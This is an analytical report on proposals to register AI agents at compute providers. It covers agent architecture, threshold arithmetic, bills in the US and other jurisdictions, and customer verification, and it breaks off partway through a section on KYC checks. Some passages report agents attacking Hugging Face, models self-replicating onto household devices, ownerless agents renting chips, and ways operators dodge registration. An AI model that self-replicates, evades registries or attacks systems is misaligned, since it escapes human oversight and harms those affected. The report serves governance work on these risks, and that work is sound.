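# Registering AI agents at compute providers and identifying unregistered ones

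## What it would mean to register AI agents at the compute provider

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or placing orders, over many steps with little human direction. Registering agents at the compute provider is a proposed rule for keeping them answerable to someone. Compute providers, the businesses that rent out computing hardware, would serve an agent only if it had a registry entry that led to its operator, the person or organisation that set it running. Several parts of the proposed rule exist separately as draft laws, technical standards and commercial products, mostly built for narrower purposes.

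The case for the rule starts with the problem that people harmed by an untraceable agent have no recourse. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) wrote about this problem after a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and industry. They cited a report by the network company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, and judged that the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents is still missing.

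### What an agent is made of, and where it runs

An agent is built around a model, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that takes in text and produces text. A model by itself does nothing in the world. Separate software, called the harness, sends the model its task and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request (for a web search or a payment, say), the harness passes the request on, returns the result to the model and repeats the process until the task is finished. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering note on the company's hosted agent service, adds two more parts. The sandbox is an environment where the agent can run code and edit files, and the session is the log of everything that has happened so far.

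An agent therefore uses computing power in three places: where the model's weights run, where the loop runs, and where its code and tools execute. A large model needs racks of specialised chips, but the loop is a light program that spends most of its time waiting for replies, and the code may be a script that finishes in seconds.

The model, the loop and the machine that executes the agent's commands can be in different places. OpenAI's *Architecture* describes a set-up for developers in which OpenAI runs the model and the loop, and the customer chooses whether the agent's commands execute in a sandbox that OpenAI hosts, on a laptop, or on the customer's own cloud service. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* covers a different toolkit, in which the customer's application runs the loop. Anthropic began with everything in one container and later split the parts, partly because customers wanted agents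 to work inside their own private clouds. Since the split, the harness sends out a command and gets text back, and it works the same way whichever machine executes the command.

A furniture maker might use an agent to reorder varnish and screws when stock runs low. The agent's loop runs on a small server that the firm rents from a cloud company. Each time stock changes, the loop calls a model at an inference provider, a business that runs models and sells access to their outputs. The model writes a short script to compare three suppliers' price lists, and the script runs in a sandbox at a specialist host. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* shows the logos of several such hosts, including Daytona, E2B and Modal. The agent then places an order on a supplier's website.

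The inference provider handles the text of every exchange, including the stock figures, the prices and the decision to buy. But if a software firm built the agent and holds the account, the provider may never learn that the furniture maker exists. The cloud company sees an account, a bill and a small process that runs day and night, sending and receiving encrypted traffic, which could be almost any web application. The sandbox host has a price-comparison script and some files, and the supplier receives an order. If the inference provider rents its chips, the company it rents from may see little more than chips under heavy load.

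So "register at the compute provider" is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these companies checks registration. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) argues that checking an agent's own code is not enough, because different actors supply the components that shape its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI both advise keeping credentials (the data an agent presents to prove a claim about itself) out of the sandbox, so that an attacker who takes over the generated code cannot steal them. A sandbox host that had to check registration would therefore need another way to get that proof.

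Providers are also limited in what they may look at. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in Harvard's law and technology journal, distinguishes usage metrics from the content of a customer's work. Encryption and company policy restrict access to the content, and the article argues that American constitutional privacy protection may be weaker for the metrics than for encrypted content. A provider with only metrics can tell that a customer is using a lot of hardware, but will find it much harder to tell whether the customer is running agents.

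### Why the compute provider

The conference paper *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest early account of the proposal to use compute providers as a checkpoint for agents. It assesses three measures for finding out who uses agents, and where, why and how: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring, and logs for later investigation. The deployer, the company that runs the model or agent and serves it to users, is the natural place for all three because it already handles the inputs and outputs.

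But users can bypass the deployer. They can download a model with public weights and run it on rented or owned hardware, or assemble an agent from several deployers' systems, none of which looks significant enough by itself to warrant scrutiny. Chan and colleagues noted that a malicious actor might do either on purpose. These workarounds matter more as downloadable models improve. By November 2025, such models trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

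In a short passage on compute providers, Chan and colleagues argue that large deployments of agents deserve the most attention, because a user with a vast number of agents can have a correspondingly large effect. Large deployments are also noticeable because they use a lot of hardware. Most will run through a provider, since renting is usually cheaper than owning at that scale and businesses rent by default. If the provider can spot a large deployment and tell that it consists of agents, it may ask the user for proof that measures such as identifiers are in place.

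The argument needs both of those conditions, and the second is doubtful for the reasons above. It also applies only at large scale, such as when somebody runs ten thousand copies of a downloaded model on rented chips. The furniture maker's loop is far too small to notice, and the model runs at an inference provider that already handles every word. A rule that no provider may serve *any* unregistered agent goes well beyond the 2024 paper and needs a separate argument for the small cases.

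Chan and colleagues suggested a second checkpoint, the companies whose tools and websites agents use. A bank could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted deployer. But an agent can avoid this check by skipping the interface built for software and using the ordinary website as a person would.

Chan and colleagues acknowledged several risks. A provider that monitors its customers' deployments may be able to infer sensitive things about them, and because a handful of companies dominate the market, monitoring their customers comes close to monitoring much of society. Providers may also have poor security, which would expose the data they collect. If useful services turn away agents from uncertified deployers, users come under pressure to buy from certified ones, whose practices may not suit them and whose market power would grow. Chan and colleagues suggested softer versions, such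 as making the standards voluntary, limiting identifiers to high-risk tools, or counting compliance in a user's favour when a court decides liability. They said that they were not advocating immediate implementation and that the measures needed further study.

Later proposals have moved towards registries without settling on the compute provider as the place to require registration. Hadfield and colleagues do list renting AI chips among the higher-risk activities for which an agent might have to supply information beyond its ID. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Estonia's government has proposed a state register that would tie an agent's code to a person. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposed US act under which the Federal Trade Commission would create a registry. Both proposals mainly concern agents that act for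 individual users in everyday dealings.

### Registered, identified, authenticated, authorised

Registration, identification, authentication and authorisation are easy to confuse. Registration means filing an entry in a database. The furniture maker records its purchasing agent under an identifier, with its own name and some facts about the agent. Identification means working out which agent one is dealing with and whose it is. Authentication means checking that the agent is the one it says it is, typically by having it prove that it holds a secret key. Authorisation means checking that the agent is allowed to do what it asks to do. The furniture maker's agent, for example, might be allowed only to buy varnish, up to a monthly limit.

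An agent can be registered and still anonymous if the registry doesn't require information about who is responsible for it. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, adopted a method that let any software register with a server and obtain credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, called this a critical security flaw because it produced large numbers of registered clients with no link to any developer or accountable party.

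Investigators can also trace agents without a general agent registry. After agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators had no such registry to consult but eventually traced the agents to OpenAI.

Authentication is weaker for agents than for people because agents can be copied. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the relevant standards, notes that anyone with access to an agent's software image, model file or access key can duplicate it indefinitely, and that no cryptographic test can tell the copies apart. A successful check therefore shows that something holds the right key, but not whether it is the furniture maker's original agent or a copy. A registry has to decide whether copies share an entry.

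Authorisation is the last step and depends on the earlier ones. In South's account, the service decides whether this agent may perform this action, for this party, at this time; authentication establishes only identity. One commercial product, the Google Cloud controls described in Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), separates these steps. Each agent receives an identity through a registry, a gateway checks that identity against the registry, and a separate set of access rules governs what the agent can reach. The product is for Google's own customers, inside Google's own cloud.

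The US standards agency NIST makes the same distinctions in a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The draft lists separate questions for industry on each topic: which facts an agent's identity must include, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to grant it no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources. The project has since released a summary of the comments it received, and NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* page lists it as still soliciting more.

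A compute provider could learn from a valid registry entry who is responsible for an agent, but not whether the agent is behaving well or whether its operator has approved what it is doing at that moment.

### Three kinds of unregistered agent

An unregistered agent is one without a valid registry entry. Agents can come to lack one in three different ways, and a registry helps more with some of these than with others.

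The operator may simply be careless. Goldstuck, in *Oracle AI World*, describes "agent sprawl", in which employees and departments set up their own agents, often without central oversight. An Oracle executive told Goldstuck that this was probably the top concern he heard from chief information officers, and that a company reorganised around agents might run hundreds of thousands of them. Oracle was announcing a registry product at the time, so the executive had a commercial interest in the problem. Writing from a legal perspective in *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) say they understand that most organisations now contain agents nobody approved, often without the directors' knowledge, but they give no count.

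Other operators conceal themselves. Hadfield and colleagues describe a malicious actor who deploys agents and covers their tracks. Such a person can decline to register, register under a false name, borrow a registered customer's account, or look for a provider that doesn't require registration. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that users can easily attach identifiers to their own agents, so an independent body may have to certify which identifiers are valid.

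Some agents may have no operator in control of them. Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility of AIs without a human principal running themselves on poorly monitored infrastructure. In October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on whether models could find vulnerable household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, copy themselves onto them and keep spreading. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with under 30 billion parameters (small by current standards) managed the individual steps but struggled to complete the sequence. The open model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Anthropic projected that, at the historical rate of improvement, small models could replicate autonomously by the end of 2026. That projection extrapolates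 from laboratory tests, but a copy running on a household device would have no compute provider that could refuse to host it.

An agent without an operator might also try to rent hardware in the ordinary way. In a press release carried by The Green Sheet's *News From the Wire*, the GPU marketplace io.net advertises a service through which agents find, rent and manage chips by themselves. *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals* (Morrison, 2026), a draft submitted by an individual to the internet standards body IETF, describes how an agent with no human or organisation behind it could enter itself in a public record, provided it pays. Such an entry would be formally valid but would name nobody to hold responsible, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

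A registry by itself therefore reaches only careless operators, who have no reason to hide and will mostly comply once the duty is clear or service depends on it. Reaching concealed operators also requires know-your-customer checks, like those banks run on new clients, and enough providers refusing service that going elsewhere is hard. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among the limits of their own registry scheme. A registry helps indirectly with agents that no operator controls. An old entry may show where an escaped agent came from, and as registration becomes more common among legitimate agents, an unregistered one becomes more suspicious.

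A working scheme would proceed in roughly this order. Lawmakers or providers decide which businesses, operators and agents the rule covers. Providers verify the customers who rent from them. Operators register their agents and keep the entries accurate, and the agents prove their connection to those entries when they act. Since some agents will never register, providers and organisations search their own systems for them, while websites and other outsiders try to recognise unidentified agents by their behaviour. Investigators trace harmful agents back to an operator where they can. Someone then has to decide whether to cut an agent off, knowing that the check will sometimes wrongly flag a legitimate customer.

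## Deciding which providers, operators and agents must register

Lawmakers would have to decide which businesses must check for registration and which agents they must check. The two decisions depend on each other. Requiring every agent to register achieves little if only the largest clouds check, because most agents are cheap enough to run elsewhere. Covering many providers does not help if the rule depends on something most of them cannot observe, such as how risky an agent's actions are.

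### Which providers would have to check

Inference providers are the strongest candidates for a registration requirement. An agent's tool requests pass through them, so they can often tell an agent from a chatbot, which most other hosts cannot. A closed model is usually sold only by its developer and a few licensed cloud companies, so a rule covering those firms could reach agents that use the model, wherever their loops run. The furniture maker's purchasing agent, for example, would fall under the rule because of the model it calls. A law written only for "compute providers" might miss inference providers, because they sell a model's outputs rather than the use of hardware, so a drafter would have to name them explicitly.

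Registration at inference providers can miss agents that use downloadable models, because anyone can run these models without such a provider. Requiring registration at specialist GPU clouds, which rent out the chips that large models need, would catch some of these agents. These clouds have fewer customers than an ordinary web host, and each customer spends more, so a check adds proportionally less to the bill. But a GPU cloud that sees only usage metrics would have to ask customers to declare what they run. Dishonest customers would lie, though a false declaration would give the provider a clear reason to close the account.

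The large general clouds rent chips, sell access to models, host sandboxes and rent out plain servers. They are easy to regulate because there are only a handful of them and they already employ compliance staff. Their plain servers are harder to cover, since any one of a vast number of small machines might be running an agent's loop. Lawmakers could apply the rules to specific services rather than whole companies. A cloud would then have to check the customers of its model service and its large chip clusters, but not those of its small servers.

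Jobs may last only seconds at sandbox hosts and at "serverless" hosts, which run a customer's code on demand without assigning it a particular machine. Looking up a registry before each job would add delay, and an outage at the registry would stop every job. It would be more sensible to check the account once and attach its registry number to every job. A host that advertises sandboxes for agents can presume that its customers run agents and ask all of them to register, but a general serverless host cannot presume this, because its customers may be running other kinds of jobs, such as resizing photographs.

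Resellers buy computing power or model access in bulk and sell it on. Their supplier knows who they are but may know nothing about their customers. If the rule covers only the supplier's direct customers, people can easily avoid it by buying through a reseller. If resellers must check their own customers too, lawmakers have to say where the chain ends. The software firm that built the furniture maker's agent, for example, also buys model access and sells a product based on it. It could count as a reseller, which must check its customers, or as the operator, which must register. Calling it the operator is simpler, but then the registry entry would identify only the software firm, and somebody would still have to ask the firm who was using the agent.

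Peer-to-peer markets match people who have spare chips with people who want to rent them. The owner might be a hobbyist with two graphics cards who cannot run a compliance department. The marketplace can handle compliance instead, because it manages the listings and usually the payments. A company such as io.net, which advertises chip rental directly to agents, would be an obvious one to cover. If a market is only software with no company in charge, lawmakers have nobody to give the duty to.

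A rule for compute providers doesn't cover people and firms that run agents on their own hardware. Lawmakers might accept this gap because few people can afford the machines for a large fleet of agents. Alternatively, they could require the operator to register. The June 2026 discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, Senator Mark Warner's U.S. Senate bill on consumer agents, does this for a narrower purpose. It counts users who operate an agent purely for personal use among the providers who must register, wherever the agent runs. A duty on operators is harder to enforce, however. A compute provider that must check registration can refuse service, but enforcing the duty on someone with a machine at home depends on that person's honesty or on somebody finding the machine.

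Any exemption will attract the customers whom the rule is meant to catch. That is an argument for covering small providers too, but compliance costs them the most relative to their income. The harm from an exemption depends largely on what the exempt provider offers. Exempting a tiny web host does little harm if an agent on its server still has to call a covered inference provider. But if a small GPU cloud is exempt, its customers can run the model there themselves and avoid both the host's check and the inference provider's.

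### Which agents would have to register

Requiring every agent to register means nobody has to classify them. It also lets a provider treat any unregistered agent as a sign that something is wrong, which it could not do if most agents were exempt.

Somebody still has to decide what an agent is. A script that sends the day's emails to a model every night and files the summaries always acts in the same order. If its owner lets the model choose what to do next, such as replying to some of the emails, most people would call it an agent. That change may take one line of code, and neither the server nor the bill will look different, so an operator who wants to avoid registering could keep calling it a script. A rule for all agents would also cover enormous numbers of harmless ones, including the hundreds of thousands that an Oracle executive thought a single reorganised company might run.

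The second option is to decide who must register by size, in line with Chan and colleagues' focus on large deployments. The natural measure would be the number of agents running at once, but a host that sees only hardware use cannot count them. Chips and spending are countable but poor substitutes, because the same fifty chips may run a thousand agents or a weather simulation with no agents at all.

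A size threshold also encourages operators to split their deployments. An operator with ten thousand agents can spread them over a hundred accounts at several providers and stay below the threshold at each. To stop this, the providers would need to know that the accounts belong to one operator, which is the kind of information registration is supposed to produce. A rule limited to large deployments therefore requires reliable customer checks before anyone can identify which deployments are large.

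A third approach is to register agents according to what they do. It seems excessive to treat the furniture maker's agent, which buys varnish up to a monthly limit, like one that moves money between bank accounts. Hadfield and colleagues suggested asking for more information before higher-risk activities. This rule is hard to apply because the compute provider does the check, but the risky action happens at the bank. Even an inference provider, which handles the request, may see only that the agent called a tool named "submit", which could place an order or file a tax return. Agents also don't have a fixed list of actions, since an agent with a web browser can attempt most of what a person can do with one.

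A rule based on actions suits a bank better than a compute provider. A provider could apply a rough version by asking operators to declare whether their agents have permission to make payments, rent hardware or change other people's systems. It would then rely on the operators' word, as a GPU cloud relies on its customers'.

Finally, lawmakers could concentrate on agents that have no human operator. There are probably few of these, and a registry entry for one would not identify a responsible person. Lawmakers can instead forbid providers to serve such an agent, or require a person to take responsibility for it first. Providers would enforce either rule by checking that each account belongs to a real person or organisation, which does not require an agent registry. An agent or a human fraudster using a stolen identity would pass that check.

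### Why thresholds designed for training miss agents

One possible way to decide which agents must register is to use the computing thresholds already in several AI laws. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Both thresholds count the operations used to make one model.

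Suppose a customer rents a server with eight GPUs, each performing about 10^15 operations a second. This is roughly the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the server can perform at most

8 × 10^15 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^23 operations a year.

To reach 10^26 it would have to run for

10^26 ÷ (2.5 × 10^23) ≈ 400 years.

Reaching even the European figure would take 40 years. To reach 10^26 within a year, the customer would need about 3,200 such chips running at full speed day and night. In practice, the customer would need more, because real workloads never keep chips fully busy.

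Eight chips can still support many agents. A model performs about two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up its weights) for every token, or fragment of a word, it processes. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so eight chips at full speed could produce 40,000 tokens a second. Chips that serve a model spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach only a tenth of full speed, they produce 4,000 tokens a second, enough for 80 agents that each write 50 tokens a second continuously. If each agent spends three quarters of its time waiting for tools to reply, the same chips can support about 320.

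These assumptions are rough, but the conclusion would hold even if they were off by a factor of ten in either direction. The law firm DWT (2026), citing an investigation by the AI evaluator METR, reports that about 700 agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face. On the assumptions above, 700 agents would need three such servers, or 24 chips. Running those chips for a week would take about 1.5 × 10^22 operations, roughly one seven-thousandth of 10^26. OpenAI's agents ran on advanced models that may have been much larger than 100 billion parameters, so the real figure could well have been higher, but it would have to be thousands of times higher to reach 10^26.

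An agent that calls a hosted model is even further from the threshold, because its own server runs only the loop. A single-core server running continuously at 10^11 operations a second would perform about 3 × 10^18 operations a year and take about 30 million years to reach 10^26.

A threshold designed to cover training will therefore cover almost no agents. It is far too high, and it counts only the operations used to make a model, so running the model afterwards adds nothing to the total, however long it runs.

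Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. A rule that applied to anyone who rents eight GPUs would cover university laboratories, animation studios and many firms with no agents, and it would still miss the cheap servers. A low threshold might work as a trigger for asking customers whether they are running agents on the chips, provided that most can answer no and carry on.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, applies its threshold to the AI system itself. It covers systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at full speed, which is close to California's figure. A customer with eight chips would need about 570 years to use that many chip-hours.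 A system that meets the threshold stays covered after development ends, even when it is answering a single request from the furniture maker's agent.

A registration rule could borrow this design and require an agent to register if the model it runs on took more than a certain amount of computing to develop. That would cover an agent whose own program runs on a small server, as long as it calls a model above the threshold. It would miss agents that run on capable small models, such as those in Anthropic's self-replication tests. The rule would also be hard to apply at a GPU cloud provider, which generally doesn't know which model a customer has loaded.

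Any fixed computing threshold will become outdated as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. The Kill Switch Act has the Secretary of Homeland Security update its definitions every year, taking into account what the systems can do, how developers release their weights and what compliance would cost small businesses. A registration law would need a similar way to update its threshold.

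The arithmetic supports different tests for different hosts. Inference providers could check agents of any size, because they can recognise tool use. GPU clouds could ask for a declaration from customers using more than a modest number of chips, since a downloaded model serving many agents needs chips to run on. Ordinary small servers could be exempt, on the reasoning that a lightweight agent loop is harmless until it calls a model. No provider has tried this combination, and its weakest part is the GPU cloud declaration.

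### What the American bills would do

Four bills in the US Congress deal with agents or the systems that power them. Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to the proposed rule because it would set up a registry at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The bill is mainly about competition. It would require large online platforms to let people send an agent to shop, post or change account settings for them, and the agent's provider would have to register to get that access.

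The June draft defines a "custodial user agent" as software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large platform, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A large platform is a consumer-facing product or service with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Anyone who offers or operates these agents must register before the agents use the platforms' interfaces. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Mark Warner's office says registration is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, like the quiz app linked to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

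Under the draft bill, providers register themselves rather than each agent, so a single registration might cover millions of agents. The FTC may let providers register by self-certifying. The FTC, or an independent certification body it recognises, then has up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not clearly require the agents to wait for the result before operating. The FTC can remove a provider from the register if its agents breach the bill's duties, which include keeping records of what they do and not acting against the user's interests. A platform can refuse agents whose provider has not registered.

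The definition also leaves out the most worrying agents. An agent that has escaped from its developer has no user who authorised it, and a fraudster's agent is unlikely to be transparent and documented. DWT points out that the bill does not address agents that control the user's browser, so an agent could avoid this check too by using the ordinary website. The furniture maker's agent would probably fall outside the bill anyway, because a varnish supplier is unlikely to have 50 million American customers.

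The draft does not require compute providers to check anything. A consumer chatbot service with enough American users would count as a large platform, because the draft covers AI services. It would have to let other people's agents in, but it would not have to check the agents that run on its own models.

The bill also leaves much about liability unresolved. According to DWT, it does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something the user never authorised. The firm gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a good hotel in New York and gets a far more expensive booking than expected. Registration would identify the agent's provider without settling who is liable for the cost.

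The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would instead direct the standards agency NIST to write guidance on finding the agents on an organisation's systems, keeping a continuous inventory of them, verifying who built and operates each one, and cutting off their access, according to Gottheimer's office in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that NIST would have a year to produce the standards and that they would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build them into how they buy and use agents.

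This bill could affect compute providers because the big clouds sell to the federal government. If a contractor must list every agent "operating on their systems", the wording in the sponsor's summary, it might have to include agents that customers run on its rented machines. That would come close to requiring compute providers to identify agents. The standards would more likely cover only a contractor's own agents and networks, since the sponsors talk about organisations protecting themselves, but the summary doesn't specify this. The bill's supporters include GoDaddy and Infoblox, which sell services built on the internet's domain name system. Both may gain business if the standards use that system, a prospect Infoblox praised.

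The Kill Switch Act would not create a registry. It would apply to companies that offer the most expensive AI systems to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from running and to suspend particular users or accounts. If a serious incident occurs, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to act. A cloud company that sells a frontier model through its own service could be covered if its revenue from the model is high enough. A company that only rents out chips probably would not be, because it does not operate the model. A company ordered to act would have to notify operators and users as far as practicable. That would be easier if it already knew who they were, but the bill does not require it to find out in advance.

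MeriTalk reports that the fourth bill, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's reasoning that agents are products, so the people who make them recklessly should answer for the harm.

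Liability could partly substitute for a registry, because a company that might have to defend itself in court has reason to keep records of its agents. But a prosecutor cannot charge an unidentified operator, so enforcing liability requires some way of tracing agents to people. A registry is also more useful if the person it identifies has some legal responsibility. Neither MeriTalk report mentions compute providers, and a host that only rented out the machine might argue that it neither operated nor developed the agent.

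None of these bills has become law. Sabin noted in September that other AI bills had made little progress this session, and MeriTalk reports that President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

### Estonia, China, the EU and New York

Estonia has gone further than most countries towards a state register of agents, though it has since narrowed its plan. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents* (2026) covered the idea in June. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* explains that the government first meant to let both individuals and companies register agents, with several agents per person. The plan now excludes companies and allows each individual one agent. Each person registering an agent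 would get an extra code, which anybody could look up in a central database to see on whose behalf the agent is acting. The code would belong to the person, and the agent would have no legal identity of its own.

Registration would be optional. The responsible minister, Liina Vahtras, told ERR News that it would create no obligation for any individual or service provider. An Estonian cloud company could therefore continue to serve unregistered agents. The narrowed bill also does not yet cover businesses, which operate most of the agents that run at scale. Vahtras (2026) had called in September, in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, for closing an accountability gap before businesses come to depend on agents.

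Critics object to more than the bill's scope. Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital government, submitted 11 pages of comments and called the bill dangerous in its current form. Arne Ansper, its development manager, argued that registering an agent gains nothing unless the agent can also prove its identity as securely as an Estonian ID card allows, and that the country's security would get worse if people handed all their powers to an agent with weaker protection. The IT industry association wanted certainty that the human remains responsible for what the agent does. Vahtras replied that the technical work was going on in parallel and that the law would do no harm if that work failed.

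That reply is sound while registration is optional, but it would not be under a compulsory rule, because providers would then be refusing service based on a code that anyone might copy. Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI* that the cabinet approved the bill, an amendment to the Public Information Act, on November 12.

China's agent interconnection standards cover how agents from different makers identify themselves and work together. Common formats would help a registry, since a provider could read an agent's identity regardless of who made the agent. But a technical standard does not by itself forbid anyone from serving an agent that ignores it. Chinese law distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones, which companies may choose to follow unless a regulation or contract requires them. Separately, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public-facing services that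 could sway public opinion to file their algorithms with the authorities. Those filings describe a company's service but do not identify who is using it to run an agent.

The EU's AI Act also requires makers of certain "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to register them in an EU database before putting them on the market. Public bodies that use such systems must register as well. An agent that sorts job applications could fall under this duty, but the varnish agent would not. Each entry describes a product rather than each customer's copy of it, so it would not show which customer's copy did something harmful. The Act also requires makers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but this does not let people know whose system it is. Neither duty falls on a company merely because it rents out hardware.

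New York is closest to having an American-style registration duty in force. The state has opened a portal where large frontier AI developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must register by January 1, 2027, the day its RAISE Act takes effect. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers. The state can penalise developers that fail to register, but they do not have to register their customers' agents. Cloud companies that develop no frontier models do not have to register at all.

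| Instrument | What it covers | Whom it binds or would bind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Consumer agents acting for users on large online platforms; FTC registry | Providers of those agents, including people who run their own; large platforms | Bill, introduced July 21, 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for most others | Bill, introduced September 9, 2026 |
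| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to shut down systems developed with over $100 million of computing power | Companies that offer such systems and earn $500 million a year from them | Bill, introduced July 23, 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents | Operators and developers of agents | Bill, announced around October 1, 2026 |
| Estonia's agent code | Optional code linking one agent to one individual | Nobody is obliged to use it | Bill, approved by the cabinet on November 12, 2026 |
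| China's agent interconnection standards | How agents identify themselves and connect | Companies that adopt them, unless a regulation makes them compulsory | Technical standards, not a statute |
| EU AI Act | Database of high-risk AI systems; telling people they are dealing with AI | Makers of AI systems; public bodies that use high-risk ones | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in |
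| New York's RAISE Act | Registration and safety reporting by frontier developers | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted; portal open, law takes effect January 1, 2027 |

The dates for the first and third bills come from official U.S. Senate and House records. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported the introduction of the Accountability Act on October 1.

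None of these instruments requires compute providers to register the agents they host or to refuse unregistered ones. No jurisdiction appears to have such a duty in force in December 2026, although it would be easy to overlook one in some country's telecoms or cloud licensing rules. Lawmakers considering obligations for compute providers have mostly focused on who the customer is.

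## Verifying the customer who rents the compute

A provider can find out who its customer is without knowing anything about the customer's agents. Most cloud companies ask new customers for little information. The US Commerce Department consulted on the subject in 2021, and its Bureau of Industry and Security summarised the replies in a proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Respondents said that providers had no common set of questions for new customers but normally asked for an email address and a way to pay.

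A know-your-customer (KYC) check tries to establish who a customer is and, if the customer is a company, who controls it. An email address and a payment card show only that the customer can pay. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a thorough check for the customers who use the most computing power. The Bureau proposed a lighter check that would have applied to the foreign customers of almost every American cloud company, but neither proposal is law.

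### How a check would work

The provider first collects information. The Bureau wanted the customer's name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, means and source of payment, and the internet addresses from which the customer manages the account. Egan and Heim would add proof of incorporation, a tax number and a list of directors, and the date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of each beneficial owner. A beneficial owner exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it. If the founder of the furniture maker owns 70 percent and a cousin owns 30 percent, the provider needs both names. Without the owners' details, a customer could hide behind a shell company, which exists only on paper.

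Next, the provider verifies what it has collected, for example by comparing it with a passport or a public company register. The Bureau would have let providers choose their own methods as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's true identity. It left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unnecessary and too burdensome.

The provider then judges how risky the customer is. Egan and Heim's warning signs include being on a US sanctions list, unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. The furniture maker, with its one small server, would raise no concern. A company formed last month that orders 500 chips and pays through an unrelated firm probably should raise concern. The Bureau left this judgement largely to the providers. The i2Coalition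 (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal did not make clear what would count as an adequate "risk-based" programme.

Providers need to keep records because investigators often arrive after the customer has left. The Bureau would have required providers to keep a description of the customer's evidence, how they checked it and how they resolved any discrepancy for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

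Egan and Heim would also have providers report to the government any customer who matches an official high-risk profile, while the Bureau wanted reports of foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

Under the Bureau's proposal, a provider that could not verify a customer could refuse to open the account, or allow some access under closer monitoring while it kept trying. It had to say in advance when it would close the account, and to offer redress to legitimate customers who failed the check. The Bureau also asked for comments on whether customers could start work before the check was complete. Allowing this would leave a serious gap for agents, since an agent can do a lot of damage within hours.

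### Egan and Heim's threshold

Microsoft and some AI researchers had already proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for AI compute, and Egan and Heim worked out how such a scheme could operate. They were worried about Chinese companies renting advanced chips that US export controls stopped them from buying, and about developers training dangerous models without the government's knowledge. Their full check would therefore apply only to customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train the leading models of 2023. They expected this to cover a handful of models.

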